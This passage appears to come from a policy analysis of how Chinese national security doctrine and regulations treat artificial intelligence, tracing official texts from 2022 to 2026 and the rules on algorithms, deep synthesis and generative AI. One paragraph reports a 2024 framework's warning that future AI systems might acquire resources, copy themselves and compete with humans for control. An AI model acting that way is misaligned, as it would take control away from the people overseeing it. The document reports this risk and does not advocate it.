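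Some foreign coverage made AI the main subject of the meeting. An Associated Press report, published in The Independent as *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023), opened with the risks of advances in AI. The Chinese report mentions AI once and describes no such risk. Still, AI comes second on a list of five, which is high for a technology that was not in the doctrine's original list of fields.

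### From Chen Yixin's article to the warnings about control

In April 2024 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in Qiushi for the doctrine's tenth anniversary. He grouped AI with biology and data as non-traditional risks that the state must control, but named no specific danger from AI. His five main tasks were to fight subversion, foreign hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage, and he placed key core technologies under the fight against hegemony. These tasks partly reflect his job, since he was writing about the duties of the state security agencies, which do not regulate software companies.

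Chen also wanted those agencies to collect large amounts of data, use powerful computing and develop advanced algorithms. He saw AI both as something to guard against and as a tool for security work. The Study Outline's section on technology security had barely mentioned AI as a tool for this work.

In its July 2024 decision on economic and political reform, the Central Committee went further than Chen by committing to build a system of AI safety supervision. The decision did not describe how the system would work.

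The clearest official statements about losing control of AI appear outside the main security texts. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a diplomatic proposal, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 a national standards committee on cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which says future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The Study Outline's technology section has nothing comparable. The framework is non-binding technical guidance written mainly for developers and regulators, so a Party secretary preparing a study session would have had little reason to read it.

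### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on the development and regulation of AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Xinhua, Xi then acknowledged that China still had weaknesses in basic AI theory and key core technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software to build an "autonomous and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. The Study Outline had treated chips as a choke point and AI as a field in which China should lead, but Xi now applied the language of self-reliance to AI as well.

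He then discussed data, industrial uses, government support and education before turning to risk. He said AI brought risks and challenges never seen before. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for use and ethical guidelines, and to build a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi's remarks changed the 2022 wording in two ways. First, the Study Outline called for monitoring and early warning for technology security in general, while Xi applied both directly to AI and added emergency response, which implies that prevention may fail. Second, "controllable" had meant only freedom from foreign suppliers, but in the passage on risk it also describes how an AI system should behave. Xi did not say what counts as an AI emergency or which body would respond to one.

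Risk takes up one of the six paragraphs in the account of his remarks. The official headline mentions self-reliance, practical applications and "healthy and orderly" development, but not the warning system.

### The white paper of May 2025

Less than three weeks later, on 12 May, the State Council Information Office published *China's National Security in the New Era*, the government's public account of the doctrine. Andrew Erickson, an American specialist on China's armed forces, posted a rough English translation with the Chinese text in *New White Paper* (2025).

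Much of the white paper's material on technology closely matches the Study Outline. The white paper names four of the book's seven targets for self-reliance, in the same order, and lists AI and quantum information first among the fields for early research. It also repeats the phrase "double-edged sword", the ethical requirements, the concern for employment and the call for legislation, though it shortens the list of fields needing laws to AI, biotechnology and self-driving. As with the Lanzhou pack, Xi's speeches could be the direct source, so the overlap is better evidence of a stable official line than of the book's influence.

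The new material is in a section on emerging domains. The paper says that governance has fallen behind innovation and that this is a long-term challenge for every country. It promises a system for supervising and assessing AI security, with regulation that responds quickly and is stricter where risks are higher. Elsewhere it warns that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring unpredictable risks that could reshape global security. The Study Outline had described the danger as coming mainly from people who misuse technology, whereas this paper says the technologies can have effects that nobody foresees.

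The white paper's plans for AI are less detailed than its plans for data. It says the Data Security Law has set up six mechanisms, including security reviews, export controls and emergency response, whereas it describes a system for AI that the state is still building. It reports 21,800 workplace accidents in 2024 and a homicide rate of 0.44 per 100,000 people, but no figures for AI incidents, so it gives officials responsible for AI no comparable number to reduce.

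### Texts from 2026 and the missing revision

In January 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session on future industries that regulation should prevent risks and still leave companies room to develop. Official commentary for National Security Education Day that April quoted the remark and named AI, gene technology and 6G networks as fields that raise new problems of security, social governance and ethics. It listed the state's responses, including the amended Cybersecurity Law and the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.

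By then China's first national education base devoted to technology security had opened in Nanjing. Its displays cover technological rivalry between great powers and the theft of secrets. A visitor would probably leave thinking that technology security is about spies and foreign competitors, much as a reader of the 2022 study packs might have.

*Study Materials for Organisational Life*, a May 2026 pack for Party members from a school of interdisciplinary science at Beijing Institute of Technology, includes a ten-page article on Xi's security doctrine. The first of Xi's activities in the pack is a meeting on basic research, which he wanted to strengthen as the foundation of China's scientific power. A science school would naturally choose that meeting, but the choice also fits the emphasis of the national texts.

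The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in March, has a part on national security. Its four chapters cover the security system, economic security, public safety and social governance, and none has AI in its title. A passage on new industries, printed by Hubei Daily (2026), lists robots and other machines with "embodied intelligence" among the future sources of growth. In the same passage, the *Outline* proposes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new products under supervision, and calls for laws on biomedicine, intelligent driving and the "low-altitude economy", which includes drones. Xi had listed self-driving and drones for legislation in 2019, so part of that work was still unfinished seven years later.

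A search found no revised edition of the Study Outline. The Party has updated similar books about every four years. It revised the 2019 general textbook in 2023, and CGTN's *Revised study outline of Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law* (2025) reports a new edition of a 2021 volume. On that pattern, a new security outline would have been due in 2026. The Study Outline predates the Commission's AI task, the promised supervision system and Xi's call for emergency response, so without a revision cadres have to learn about these from newer texts.

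### The AI rules before and after April 2022

The study outline called for officials to speed up legislation on AI, but regulators were already at work. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law had taken effect in 2021. In March 2022, a month before the outline came out, the Party and the State Council issued guidance on the ethics of science and technology. The first national rules for a particular use of AI also took effect that March. They covered the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online.

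| In force from | Rule | Main requirements or commitments on AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Companies register algorithms that can sway public opinion and let users turn off personal recommendations |
| January 2023 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" | Companies label synthetic media that could mislead people and verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Providers use lawful training data, keep out banned content and undergo a security assessment if their services can sway public opinion |
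| September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | Companies add visible labels and hidden marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The state supports AI research and computing power, improves ethical rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision |

Four of the five rules took effect after the book appeared, but that does not show that the book caused them. Regulators had published a draft of the deep synthesis provisions in January 2022, three months before the launch. The sentence on legislation came from Xi's 2019 speech, so a ministry could have followed it without the book. The sudden spread of chatbots is a more obvious cause of the rules on generative AI. Showing that the book had an effect would require evidence such as a drafting note that cites it or an official who recalls using it, and neither has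 come to light.

The same pattern holds for other items on the book's list, so the list is a poor guide to which laws were missing in 2022. Implanting gene-edited human embryos had been a crime since March 2021, yet the book still listed gene editing a year later. A national regulation on drone flights took effect in January 2024, after years of drafting.

The content of the AI rules also draws little on the Study Outline's technology section. Many of their strictest duties apply to services that can sway public opinion, and the generative AI measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. These concerns belong to the chapter on political security. The generative AI measures also exempt research that a company has not offered to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory training a powerful model until it releases a service.

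China has been slow to pass the general AI law that some Chinese scholars wanted. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's healthy development. The amended Cybersecurity Law put AI safety into a national statute for the first time, but its article on AI mostly sets out what the state will support and supervise, and places few direct obligations on developers.

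### AI safety as a priority, and what still comes before it

AI safety has arguably become a security priority in its own right. Since 2023 the Commission has named it as a task, the Central Committee has called for a supervision system, and Xi has asked for emergency response. Officials can be asked to report on these duties, which go well beyond the Study Outline's single clause about legislation. The standards committee's concern with loss of control also suggests that some of the state's advisers see AI itself as a source of danger, apart from foreign pressure or political dissent.

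The order of topics in these texts is some evidence that self-reliance and Party control still come first. The Commission put political security before AI, and Xi discussed chips before risk. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, also found that political security remained central to the doctrine at the start of Xi's third term. But order alone is weak evidence, because Party writers put political security first whatever they are discussing, and an official can treat AI as urgent without listing it first.

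A better test is whether a document tells officials which goal to put first when two conflict. The white paper does this explicitly for Party control, stating that the state plans security in every other field from the standpoint of political security. If a technically reliable AI system helped people organise against the Party, an official would know to put political security first. The content rules for generative AI suggest the same priority.

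The conflict between safety and self-reliance is less settled. The white paper calls a lack of development "the greatest insecurity", and Xi wants China to seize the lead in AI while preventing its risks. Neither explains what should happen if a safety problem could be solved only by delaying a Chinese model. Officials therefore have clear orders to catch up in chips and software, and more and more orders to monitor AI, but no stated level of danger at which they must stop a project.
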